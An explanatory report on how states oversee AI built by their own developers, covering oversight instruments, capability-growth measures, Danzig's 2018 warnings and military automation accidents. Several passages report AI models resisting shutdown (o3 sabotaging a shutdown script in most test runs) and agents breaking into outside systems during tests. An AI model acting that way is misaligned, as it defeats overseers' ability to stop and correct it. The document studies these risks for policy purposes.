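# Oversight of AI systems built by a state's own developers

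## What counts as a domestic AI threat, and which instruments a state has

A domestic AI threat is a danger to a state from artificial intelligence that its own agencies or companies build. Governments mostly plan their defences against adversaries, meaning hostile states and the groups that act for them, and tend to count domestic AI developers as an asset against them. It is an open question whether governments are right to put foreign threats first. A domestic developer's system can also harm its own country, and a government that wants to prevent this has to oversee people who work much faster than legislatures do.

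The systems that matter most are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most come from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers and customers increasingly run them as agents, giving the model tools such as a browser or a terminal and letting it work through a task of many steps by itself. Two government bodies test frontier models: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

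People who work in national security still put the foreign threat first. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 practitioners, 87 percent of whom serve or have served in the United States government. About 72 percent placed misuse by adversaries among their top three AI threats, compared with 39 percent for humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. The median respondent gave a 33 percent chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, but estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15 to 75 percent. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned against building superintelligent AI, supported the survey. Responses closed on 15 July 2026, days before OpenAI and Anthropic began to disclose that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

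The ranking is also less conclusive than it seems, because "adversarial misuse" describes the user, and a hostile intelligence service can misuse either an American model or one of its own.

### Four routes to harm

A domestically built system can harm its own state by accident. The most serious kind of accident is loss of control, in which a system acts in ways its builders or operators did not intend and they do not stop it in time. Accidents also include failures by systems that are not agents, such as a benefits system that wrongly cuts off payments. Goldstein's *Artificial Intelligence Is Facing a Crisis of Control* collects warnings from tests by AI companies and outside groups, including a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote code to block its own shutdown. Such stress tests show that a model can behave this way under contrived conditions, but they are weak evidence of how often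 it will do so in ordinary use.

Misuse by a customer is different because the system does what the user asks, and the threat comes from the user. The customer may be a fraudster, a terrorist group or a foreign intelligence service that buys access under a false name.

Another threat is abuse by whoever controls the system, whether the developer or the government. Mass surveillance of a state's own citizens is the standard example. Such abuse requires no adversary, and the agencies that would normally investigate a security threat may be the ones responsible for it. Practitioners seem less concerned about this than about other dangers. Of the limits on AI that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked them about, the one on mass surveillance drew the least support, at 52 percent.

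Theft by an adversary is both a domestic and a foreign threat, because the adversary gains a capability that the victim's own industry paid to build. A thief can copy the model's trained parameters, or can extract its abilities by questioning it as a user would. Training a rival model on the answers is called distillation. Goldstein recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese start-ups of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million conversations with its Claude model. If the accusation is right, the thieves were formally customers, so the episode was both misuse and theft. An adversary does not need to steal an open-weight model, because the developer publishes the trained parameters and cannot recall them afterwards.

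Any comparison of foreign and domestic threats depends on how one classifies them. An attack that a foreign intelligence service carries out with an American model is a foreign threat if classified by the attacker's intent, but a domestic one if classified by who could most easily have denied it access to the model.

### Who builds the system, and who pays for it

A state's control over an AI system depends on its relation to the developer. If a government body builds the system, ministers can order changes, and trade secrecy does not limit their access to information about it. The weakness is that the government is then supervising itself. A private company decides what to train and when to release it, and the state has only the powers over it that legislation provides.

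Private development that the state buys falls between these. Procurement, the rules and contracts through which a government buys goods and services, can give a department rights over a product that no regulator holds. Those rights cover only the product, though, and the department wants it delivered. In its January 2026 strategy, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon ranks the risks of moving too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the degree to which a system follows its makers' intentions). A department with those priorities is unlikely to inspect what it buys strictly.

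### What each instrument can compel

A state has roughly eight instruments for dealing with domestic developers.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Information duties | Developers within the scope of a statute | Published safety plans, confidential reports, notice of incidents by a deadline |
| Testing | Developers under a legal or contractual duty; otherwise only volunteers | Access to a model for government or outside examiners |
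| Contract terms | Suppliers that want the government's business | Limits on use, security measures, access to records, on pain of losing the contract |
| Licensing | Anyone who wants to carry on the licensed activity | Evidence of safety before work or release begins; a halt if the regulator withdraws the licence |
| Export control | Holders of controlled technology | No transfer to specified countries or foreign nationals without permission |
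| Liability | Parties whom a court finds responsible | Compensation, and sometimes a court order to stop |
| External audit | Developers that agree to it or that a statute obliges | Inspection of their claims and controls by an outside body |
| Legislative inquiry | Witnesses and holders of records | Testimony and documents, under subpoena if necessary |

Two of these instruments apply more broadly than their names suggest. Export controls can apply within the country, because letting a foreign employee or customer use a technology may count as an export even if the technology never leaves. In the United States, the government's power as a buyer includes designating a company a supply-chain risk, a finding that the supplier endangers government systems, which can exclude it from contracts.

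Liability applies mainly after damage has occurred, although the prospect of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful beforehand. An inquiry can start quickly but has little direct effect on what a developer does. Within two weeks of OpenAI's first account of its July 2026 incident, a House subcommittee had asked the company for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general had told it to preserve its records. Neither step required OpenAI to change how it ran its agents.

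Every other instrument depends on information, which the American state is poorly placed to get. Most of what the public knows about AI risks has come from the companies, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) observes, and the Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two federal bills that would change this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They would also have to publish how they weigh risk assessments before using a model internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would also cover unreleased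 models, including any that, unprompted, prove able to materially speed up or automate AI research.

Proposals differ on how much the law should require AI companies to disclose, and companies sometimes favor stricter requirements than others do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that laboratories should be required to track and publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI development. Fist and colleagues want companies to share most of that information voluntarily. They would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave.

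Testing and auditing AI systems both require competent people. In their foreword to the practitioner survey, the retired general Jack Shanahan and the think-tank head Philip Reiner point to agreement that the United States government lacks dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. Private groups fill part of the gap, but on the companies' terms. Four researchers from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026 to find out how far AI was accelerating the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go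 faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders to take METR's judgement on trust. Companies still decide whether to grant this kind of access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, and it falls far short of the independence that bank examiners have.

### Keeping pace

Oversight keeps pace when an instrument takes effect soon after the capability or harm that it addresses has appeared. The measure is a delay with two parts. If a capability appears on date A, the state learns of it on date K, and an instrument takes effect on date E, then

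E − A = (K − A) + (E − K).

An incident-reporting law shortens the time a state takes to learn of a threat, and emergency powers shorten the time it takes to act. The total delay can be negative, as when a licensing rule takes effect before anyone builds the system it covers. A rule can also take effect promptly and accomplish nothing, so a short delay doesn't show that an instrument is good.

Date A is often earlier than it looks from outside. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's researchers found three unreleased models at Anthropic, the first of which had finished training in July 2026. A government that counts from product launches would already have been months late when METR reported in November.

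How much a delay matters depends on how fast the technology moves in the meantime. The best-known yardstick is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

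P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the work, and says nothing about how long an agent can run unattended.

In January 2026 METR (2026) put the doubling time of this horizon at 196.5 days over the whole series and 130.8 days for models since 2023. By November the commonly cited figure was four months, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, gives for METR's original plot. The old tasks had by then become too easy, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November, reported new measurements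 on longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models remained weaker at work that required judgement. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant. A systematic error in those timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could still be biased if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

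Results from real work inside the companies are more mixed. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, applies a stricter standard of 80 percent success and finds that agents meet it only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from benchmarks give task lengths 33 to 41 times greater. He also argues that the OpenAI figure grew much more slowly than those extrapolations between June and October, though this is based on a few months of data from one company.

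METR, by contrast, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Four months is therefore a reasonable working figure for tasks that a computer can score, but it is unreliable for other tasks.

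Suppose a regulator takes two years to draft a binding rule, consult on it and bring it into force. If the length of task that AI agents can manage doubles every four months, it will double six times in those two years, growing by a factor of 64. Agents that could manage a one-hour task when drafting began would manage a 64-hour task when the rule took effect. The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. It would be about 102 if the doubling time were 10 percent shorter, about 44 if it were 10 percent longer, and only 13 with the 196.5-day figure. Over a 72-hour reporting deadline, task length would grow by less than 2 percent on the same four-month assumption.

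Even a factor of 64 does not correspond to a fixed increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in length.

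Task length shows how far the systems in use have moved beyond those that the drafters of a rule had in front of them, which helps in judging a delay, but it does not measure danger. Danger depends on what the system can reach, who is using it and for what, which safeguards are in place and whether anyone can undo the damage. An agent with the right password can delete a hospital's records in seconds, while one that spends the equivalent of a working week tidying up old software may threaten nobody. Goldstein describes an experiment in which researchers had a drug-design model reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and the model generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents within six hours. Someone would still have had to make the chemicals, but a model this narrow cannot be placed on METR's chart.

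## Danzig's 2018 argument that states lose control of what they build

In May 2018 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Technology Roulette* by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. The report, which covers AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems, warns American national security officials to expect failures in their own technology. It predicts that the national security establishment will repeatedly, and in different ways, "lose control of what it creates". Open Philanthropy, a foundation, funded the report and later gave CNAS $400,352 so that Danzig could take its ideas to officials in the United States and abroad.

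Danzig accepted the pursuit of military superiority as an appropriate priority, according to CNAS, but he denied that achieving it would make the country secure.

### From superiority to accidents

Superiority is usually justified as a deterrent, since an enemy who expects to lose will probably not attack. But deterrence cannot prevent accidents, because nobody chooses to have them. Danzig writes that it "discourages malevolence, not inadvertence". A country could therefore double its lead over every rival without becoming any less exposed to its own mistakes.

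Danzig thinks a state that builds new military technologies becomes more exposed to losing control of them. The technologies are complex and opaque, so even their designers cannot foresee everything they will do, and they are too new for anyone to have much experience with them. They also interact. Ten systems that can all affect one another form 45 pairs to test, and twenty form 190. Danzig expects accidents, sabotage and "emergent effects", meaning behaviour that nobody designed and that arises when systems interact. Sabotage is an enemy's act, but it depends on weaknesses in the system.

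Danzig's evidence comes from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital information systems. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018), which combines an interview with him and cases from his work and other sources, describes the Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll. The explosion exceeded its estimated yield and the fallout contaminated more than 600 people. In another case, the United States accidentally dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina, though neither detonated. Such cases show that organisations make serious mistakes even with weapons they have every reason to handle carefully, but they are little help in estimating how often, because a list of accidents omits the times when nothing went wrong.

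Scholars disagree about how far accidents can be prevented. "Normal accidents" theory holds that failures are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and interact in complicated ways. "High reliability" theorists point to organisations that have run dangerous systems for years with few failures. Danzig is closer to the normal-accidents view. *Machine Failing* (2024) faults both theories for neglecting how armed forces acquire their systems. Militaries often leave software to contractors and give the people who will use it little say, so a battlefield accident can start with a design decision made decades earlier. That would be fairly good news for oversight, since a government can change how it buys software more easily than it can make war less complex.

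Danzig saw "little and declining benefit" in the standard reassurance of 2018, that a human would stay "in the loop" and have the final say on using force. Commanders now rarely see the enemy directly. They act on what appears on a screen after computers combine data from radar, satellites and drones. In a hypothetical example from Breaking Defense, a cybersecurity system blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid, so the human who decides whether to retaliate is considering the wrong country.

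Handing control back to a person in an emergency can fail too. A minor sensor fault switched off the autopilot of Air France flight 447, the junior pilot pulled up until the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines a related weakness, the tendency of users to trust an automated system so much that they miss its errors. In March 2026, CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* still treated human control of a war at machine speed as an open question. People can still serve as a safeguard by limiting beforehand what a system can reach, which is a different job from approving its output in the last few seconds.

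Other countries then acquire the technology. Danzig holds that proliferation "almost invariably closely follows" innovation, citing the atomic bomb, satellites and stealth aircraft. The new owners may care less about safety than the United States does, or have less money for it. A pathogen or computer virus they accidentally release may also spread beyond their borders. An American breakthrough can therefore expose Americans to other countries' accidents as well as their own.

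Danzig probably overstates how fast technologies spread, at least for nuclear weapons. He himself points out that the world has nine nuclear powers, while many experts in the 1960s expected dozens. But software is much easier to copy than a bomb, and he notes that a nuclear weapon, unlike an AI system, cannot copy itself or change its own controlling code.

### What Danzig recommended

Danzig expects accidents whatever anyone does, so much of his advice is about coping with them. He wants the military to shift some of its effort from preparing for attacks to preparing for its own failures. He also wants designers to build in ways to contain a failure and recover from it. Waiting to do this until a country depends on a technology is "exceedingly costly, perhaps impossible", as the insecurity of digital networks shows.

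An off switch is one such feature. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, shut itself down after a set time, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was trying to design similar switches for altered genes. Danzig also called for more red teams, outsiders whose job is to find what a system's builders have missed.

Some oversight would take place before anyone built the technology. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, already had a checklist for proposed programmes, and Danzig reproduced it in his report. Its questions include how long a rival state or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, how foreign intelligence might misread the programme, and whether defences could be developed first. In The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk High Payoff Research*, IARPA's director, Jason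 Matheny, described the hardest question as whether the inventors would regret having invented the technology if it leaked. But the checklist covers only programmes that IARPA funds.

Danzig's most demanding recommendation is to help potential opponents avoid accidents, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, joint contingency plans, norms and treaties. The aim is to protect Americans, who could also be harmed by radiation or a malfunctioning AI system that another country accidentally releases.

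Danzig was writing for a national security establishment that designed much of its own technology. By 2026 private companies were leading much of the work on frontier AI, and CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026) predicts that their commercial incentives will affect whether the systems behave reliably and stay controllable. A department that buys a finished model cannot redesign it, so it now needs a contract or a law to make the engineers follow Danzig's advice on design.

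### An invented example of expected loss

Danzig concedes that nobody can reliably estimate the risks he describes. A simple calculation shows what one would need to know. Suppose a state suffers *a* adversary events a year at a cost of *X* each, and *o* accidents with its own systems at a cost of *Y* each. Its expected annual loss is

L = aX + oY.

The figures below are invented, and every event in them costs 100.

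| Invented scenario | Adversary events a year | Own accidents a year | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the state builds more | 0.10 | 0.02 | 12 |
| It builds more and accidents quadruple | 0.05 | 0.08 | 13 |
| It builds more and accidents double | 0.05 | 0.04 | 9 |

In both of the lower rows, building more halves the number of adversary events, but it leaves the state worse off in one and better off in the other. If accidents and adversary events are equally harmful, the state breaks even at an accident rate of 0.07, 3.5 times the original. If accidents quadruple, building more still leaves the state better off provided that an adversary event does more than 1.2 times as much harm as an accident.

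So the answer depends on how many attacks the new systems prevent, how many accidents they cause and how much harm each kind of event does. No one has good figures for any of these, partly because nobody can count the attacks that a deterrent prevented. Military planners also tend to expect too much of new weapons in the short run, as *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* documents. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic rail gun before cancelling it in 2021. The Pentagon mothballed its airborne laser in 2011, after a former Air Force secretary had suggested that it might rank with the atomic bomb. If building more reduced adversary events only to 0.08 a year, a doubling of accidents would bring the total back to 12 and cancel the benefit.

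The same article also warns against being too pessimistic about the long run. Stealth and precision weapons helped the American-led coalition win the ground war against Iraq in 100 hours in 1991. A technology's benefits may be real but arrive late, after the period when its accidents are most frequent.

The accident rate is no easier to estimate, even for nuclear weapons, which have been studied closely for decades. Records at the National Security Archive describe accidents in the 1960s in which weapons went missing, broke up and scattered plutonium, or risked detonating. Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* emphasises that the accidents it lists, including those at Thule and Palomares, never led to an inadvertent detonation. The observed rate is therefore zero if one counts only inadvertent detonations, but well above zero if one counts all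 these accidents. Even eighty years without a detonation would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true rate of up to about 0.037 a year, which is nearly the doubled accident rate in the example.

The nuclear record may also be a poor guide to AI. The Nautilus Institute attributes that record to simple mechanical safeguards and rigorous procedures, but frontier models are complex.

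The average harm per accident is probably the hardest quantity to estimate, because it depends on a few extreme cases that may never have occurred. It is also linked to the other quantities. A system powerful enough to halve the number of attacks on a country would probably have more harmful accidents than the systems it replaced. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) considers the assumption that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give whoever built it a decisive military advantage. If so, losing control of it would be correspondingly disastrous for the state that built it and for everyone else.

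### The case that falling behind is worse

The example assumes that the threat from adversaries stays at 0.10 if the state builds nothing new. Advocates of speed would reject that assumption, since rivals keep building. If adversary events would rise to 0.20 a year without new building, the state's expected loss would be 22, and building more would be much the better choice even if accidents quadrupled. A defeat might also cause a loss far greater than 100. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a nation that alone possessed superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Countries recover from most accidents but may not recover from a defeat of that kind.

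Danzig's own premise that other militaries have lower safety standards supports this side of the argument, because it may be safer for the most careful country to develop the technology first than to let a careless one lead.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that a treaty would restrain only the United States, where courts enforce agreements, because the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side ignored the rules. China is behind in models and in the hardware to run them, so it gains from anything that slows everyone else down. Dodge and Hochberg cite Germany, which violated the Treaty of Versailles without serious consequences, and the Soviet Union, which had a poor record of complying with arms control. Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision,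 sometimes ended up supplying weapons programmes.

Dodge and Hochberg are equally dismissive of verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same AI model can do legal work, prepare phishing attacks and help with protein design in one day without any change that an inspector could see. They want the United States to deny rivals access to chips, software and skilled people while developing AI as quickly as possible.

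They concede that home-built systems are not safe. They cite shutdown tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The two authors disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing these figures. They treat this lack of safety as a reason to keep such systems away from adversaries, but do not consider whether it might also be a reason to build them more slowly.

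Their case is persuasive about a treaty that relies on good faith but less convincing about computing power. They call computing power unsuitable for inspections or ceilings, yet their own policy depends on controlling who gets it. They also report that this control works badly at present, with at least eleven Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. If governments became good enough at tracking chips to deny them to China, they would have some of what they need to verify an agreement, but not all of it, because counting chips inside China is harder than stopping them at a border, and a count does not reveal what the chips are computing.

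The history is also more mixed than Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that the Baruch Plan, the first attempt to put nuclear technology under international control, failed. Test-ban and nonproliferation agreements still followed, as did protocols and shared safety technologies during the Cold War. A 2019 essay in Foreign Affairs argued that the perception of a race was the greater danger because it would push every country to deploy unsafe systems. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) shows specialists still debating whether the race or the uncertain period before human-level AI posed the greater risk.

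Even if falling behind is the larger danger, safety at home can still be worth pursuing. In the invented scenario where the state builds more and accidents quadruple, the loss is 13. If testing and safer design cut accidents from 0.08 to 0.04 but slowed development, so that adversary events fell to 0.07 rather than 0.05, the loss would be 11. Oversight would be worth having until the delay pushed adversary events up to 0.09, by which point the state would have given up four-fifths of the security it had gained by building. The dispute is about how much security particular safety measures would sacrifice, and neither side has measured that.

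Some analysts treat speed and safety as compatible. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience and risk management are core parts of a competitive AI strategy. A few months after Danzig's report, the American research organisation CNA (2018) noted that AI could also reduce risks in war, but warned that militaries concentrating on a new capability may overlook what it takes to use it safely.

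### One state's accident as everyone's problem

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the race is real and doubt that voluntary pauses by industry can change it. But they argue that a state that loses control of its AI in a rush for superiority "jeopardizes the security of all states", and that one that keeps control of a sufficiently powerful system threatens its rivals' survival. Other governments therefore have a motive to stop such a project whether or not they expect the state to keep control.

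"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by disrupting a training run with a cyberattack or, at the extreme, by bombing a data centre. This partly answers Danzig's point that deterrence cannot prevent accidents, because the threat of sabotage might deter a state from starting a reckless project in the first place.

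The scheme has weaknesses. Governments would have to know what their rivals were building and agree, at least tacitly, on what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves class surveillance of rival projects and the setting of escalation thresholds as "wicked" problems, which have no purely technical fix. And if rivals did respond to a build-up with sabotage, building more could increase the number of adversary events, which it was meant to reduce.

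A danger that crosses borders also limits what one country can achieve through caution. Suppose, again with invented figures, that five countries each have 0.02 accidents a year and that every accident causes a loss of 100 in each country. Each country's expected loss is 10 a year, and its own restraint can remove at most 2 of that. This supports the argument that restraint at home is futile, but frontier AI is much more concentrated than in this example. If one country's developers accounted for four-fifths of the accidents, its domestic rules could address 8 of the 10. Most frontier developers are in the United States, so American oversight could do more for everyone's safety than any other single country's.

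### Who says in 2026 that the threat is home-built

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that security planning still tends to focus on external threats. The Hoover Institution's *Strategic Surprise* (2026) observes that the term makes most people think of Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In April 2026 a Fox News opinion columnist, who claimed half a century of experience tracking threats to American security, described AI as a danger "we are building ourselves". The columnist supports the race with China and its pace, but fears that in trying to win, the United States will build the same kind of automated surveillance and control that China has, and asks Congress for binding standards on human oversight of government decisions. The columnist is warning about the abuse of power, whereas Danzig was mainly concerned with error.

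The following month, Ball (2026) and a co-author from the other party wrote in *A.I. Is a National Security Risk. We Aren't Doing Nearly Enough* that AI itself posed immediate risks to national security and that Washington had no strong plan for dealing with them. Both had worked on AI policy, under different presidents. Goldstein thought Washington was years away from consensus on these risks.

Leah Siskind, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, rejected the language of lost control. She published *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* in The National Interest in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. She pointed out that people had lowered the model's safety limits, designed the supposedly sealed environment, and given the agents a tool that could reach the internet. She considers each decision reviewable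 and preventable, and wants stronger federal oversight. Danzig would presumably reply that people who review every decision will still miss something. Siskind's point remains important for liability, because a company that describes a failure as something that happened to it is also disclaiming responsibility.

Those who put competition first have not changed their minds. In July 2026, Dodge and Hochberg argued for maximum speed and described an American government already committed to winning the race. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper from February 2026, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues predict that AI will reshape the balance of power among nations. They may be right, but OpenAI sells the technology that governments would buy if they believed the prediction.

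In 2018 Danzig wanted the military to think harder about what it was building, but by 2025 he was worried that it would not be ready for what was already coming. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security* (2025), he criticised the government for failing to prepare for AI's effect on cybersecurity and urged it to act quickly. ChinaTalk's interview *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, recorded in July 2025, attributes the failure to slow adaptation and a bias towards the present.

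## Accidents and unlawful decisions from governments' own automated systems

Danzig's warning that states lose control of what they build can be tested against three older systems, because lengthy official investigations have documented the harm and much of what caused it. The Patriot missile battery and the bridge controls of the destroyer USS John S. McCain belonged to the American military. The third system, Robodebt, was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments. All three were rule-based automation, meaning that people wrote explicit instructions and computers carried them out. Calling them AI would be misleading, because none of them learned from data.

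### Patriot, 2003

Patriot's radar tracks nearby objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one as an aircraft or a type of missile, based partly on its flight path and partly on whether it answers an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

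In *Patriot Wars*, the Army psychologist John Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in much more crowded airspace, and the Army at first told crews not to use the mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each interception. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that the Army was heading for trouble, but his warning had no effect.

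Late on 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado descending towards an air base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The aircraft's path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed one coming straight at them. The Tornado did not answer the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, probably because of a power failure that its cockpit did not display. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of less than ten seconds.

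The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Ministry of Defence found the classification criteria far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just the known Iraqi threat. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

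Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby, so that someone would check again before anything fired. On 2 April a battery reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of radar interference. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at any threat on its screen, so taking them off standby launched an interceptor. It hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

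These two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units, but they were very rare relative to the 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, noted that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a tiny error rate could kill someone. A classifier that performs very well in testing can therefore still be dangerous where real targets are scarce. For illustration, if the computer had mistaken one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms over the war, in addition to the alarms for the nine real missiles that Patriot engaged. Nearly a third of all alarms would then have been for friendly aircraft.

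The Defense Science Board also found that IFF had performed poorly in many earlier training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. Hawley found that operational tests had also exposed the classification errors. Yet the Army did not fully correct the software or teach crews about the problem, and it had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

After the second shootdown, the Air Force took over Patriot's firing decisions, and no battery fired again during the war. Hawley, who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, reports that friendly-fire errors like those of 2003 were still frequent in a later test of software meant to correct the faults. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* describes the problems as corrected, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that such errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

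### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

The crew of the USS John S. McCain steered with touch screens. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, in the crowded Singapore Strait, the commanding officer noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the ship's speed at the same time. At 5:19, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*, the officer ordered a sailor at the neighbouring station to take over the throttles.

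While transferring throttle control to another station, someone unintentionally transferred steering control as well. Steering remained available from that station throughout, but the helmsman believed the ship had lost it. The throttles were not linked, so the sailor at the other station then slowed only one of the two propellers, and the ship swung faster to port. At 5:24 it hit the tanker Alnic MC. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

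The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, found no malfunction in the steering. According to its findings, which the boating magazine PassageMaker reproduces, pressing an emergency button once would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. But the bridge's written procedures did not explain how to transfer steering between stations, the crew's training had not covered it adequately, and the sailors on watch were acutely fatigued. The touch-screen design made their mistakes more likely. The NTSB concluded in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of its own ship.

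The accident could happen only because the ship was running in a backup mode, which removed a safeguard against transferring the steering by mistake. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explains that the commander had got used to this mode partly because he could not understand some automated functions. Sailors told Navy investigators that they regularly switched off the touch screen to avoid moving the rudder by accident. The software did what its designers intended, so a test that checked only for malfunctions would have passed the system.

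Professional Mariner reports that the commander pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018. In August 2019 the Navy announced that, starting the following summer, it would replace the touch screens on its destroyers with mechanical controls, which crews had overwhelmingly preferred when asked.

### Three explanations of the military accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his normal accident theory that complex, tightly linked systems are bound to fail eventually. His best-known example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency system could not replace them because someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Another valve then stuck open, and the operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover it.

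Each fault was minor and preventable, but nobody could have foreseen the combination. Perrow argues that good management cannot fully solve the problem. When one failure quickly sets off the next, someone has to command from the centre, but in a complex system, the people on the spot have to make the decisions.

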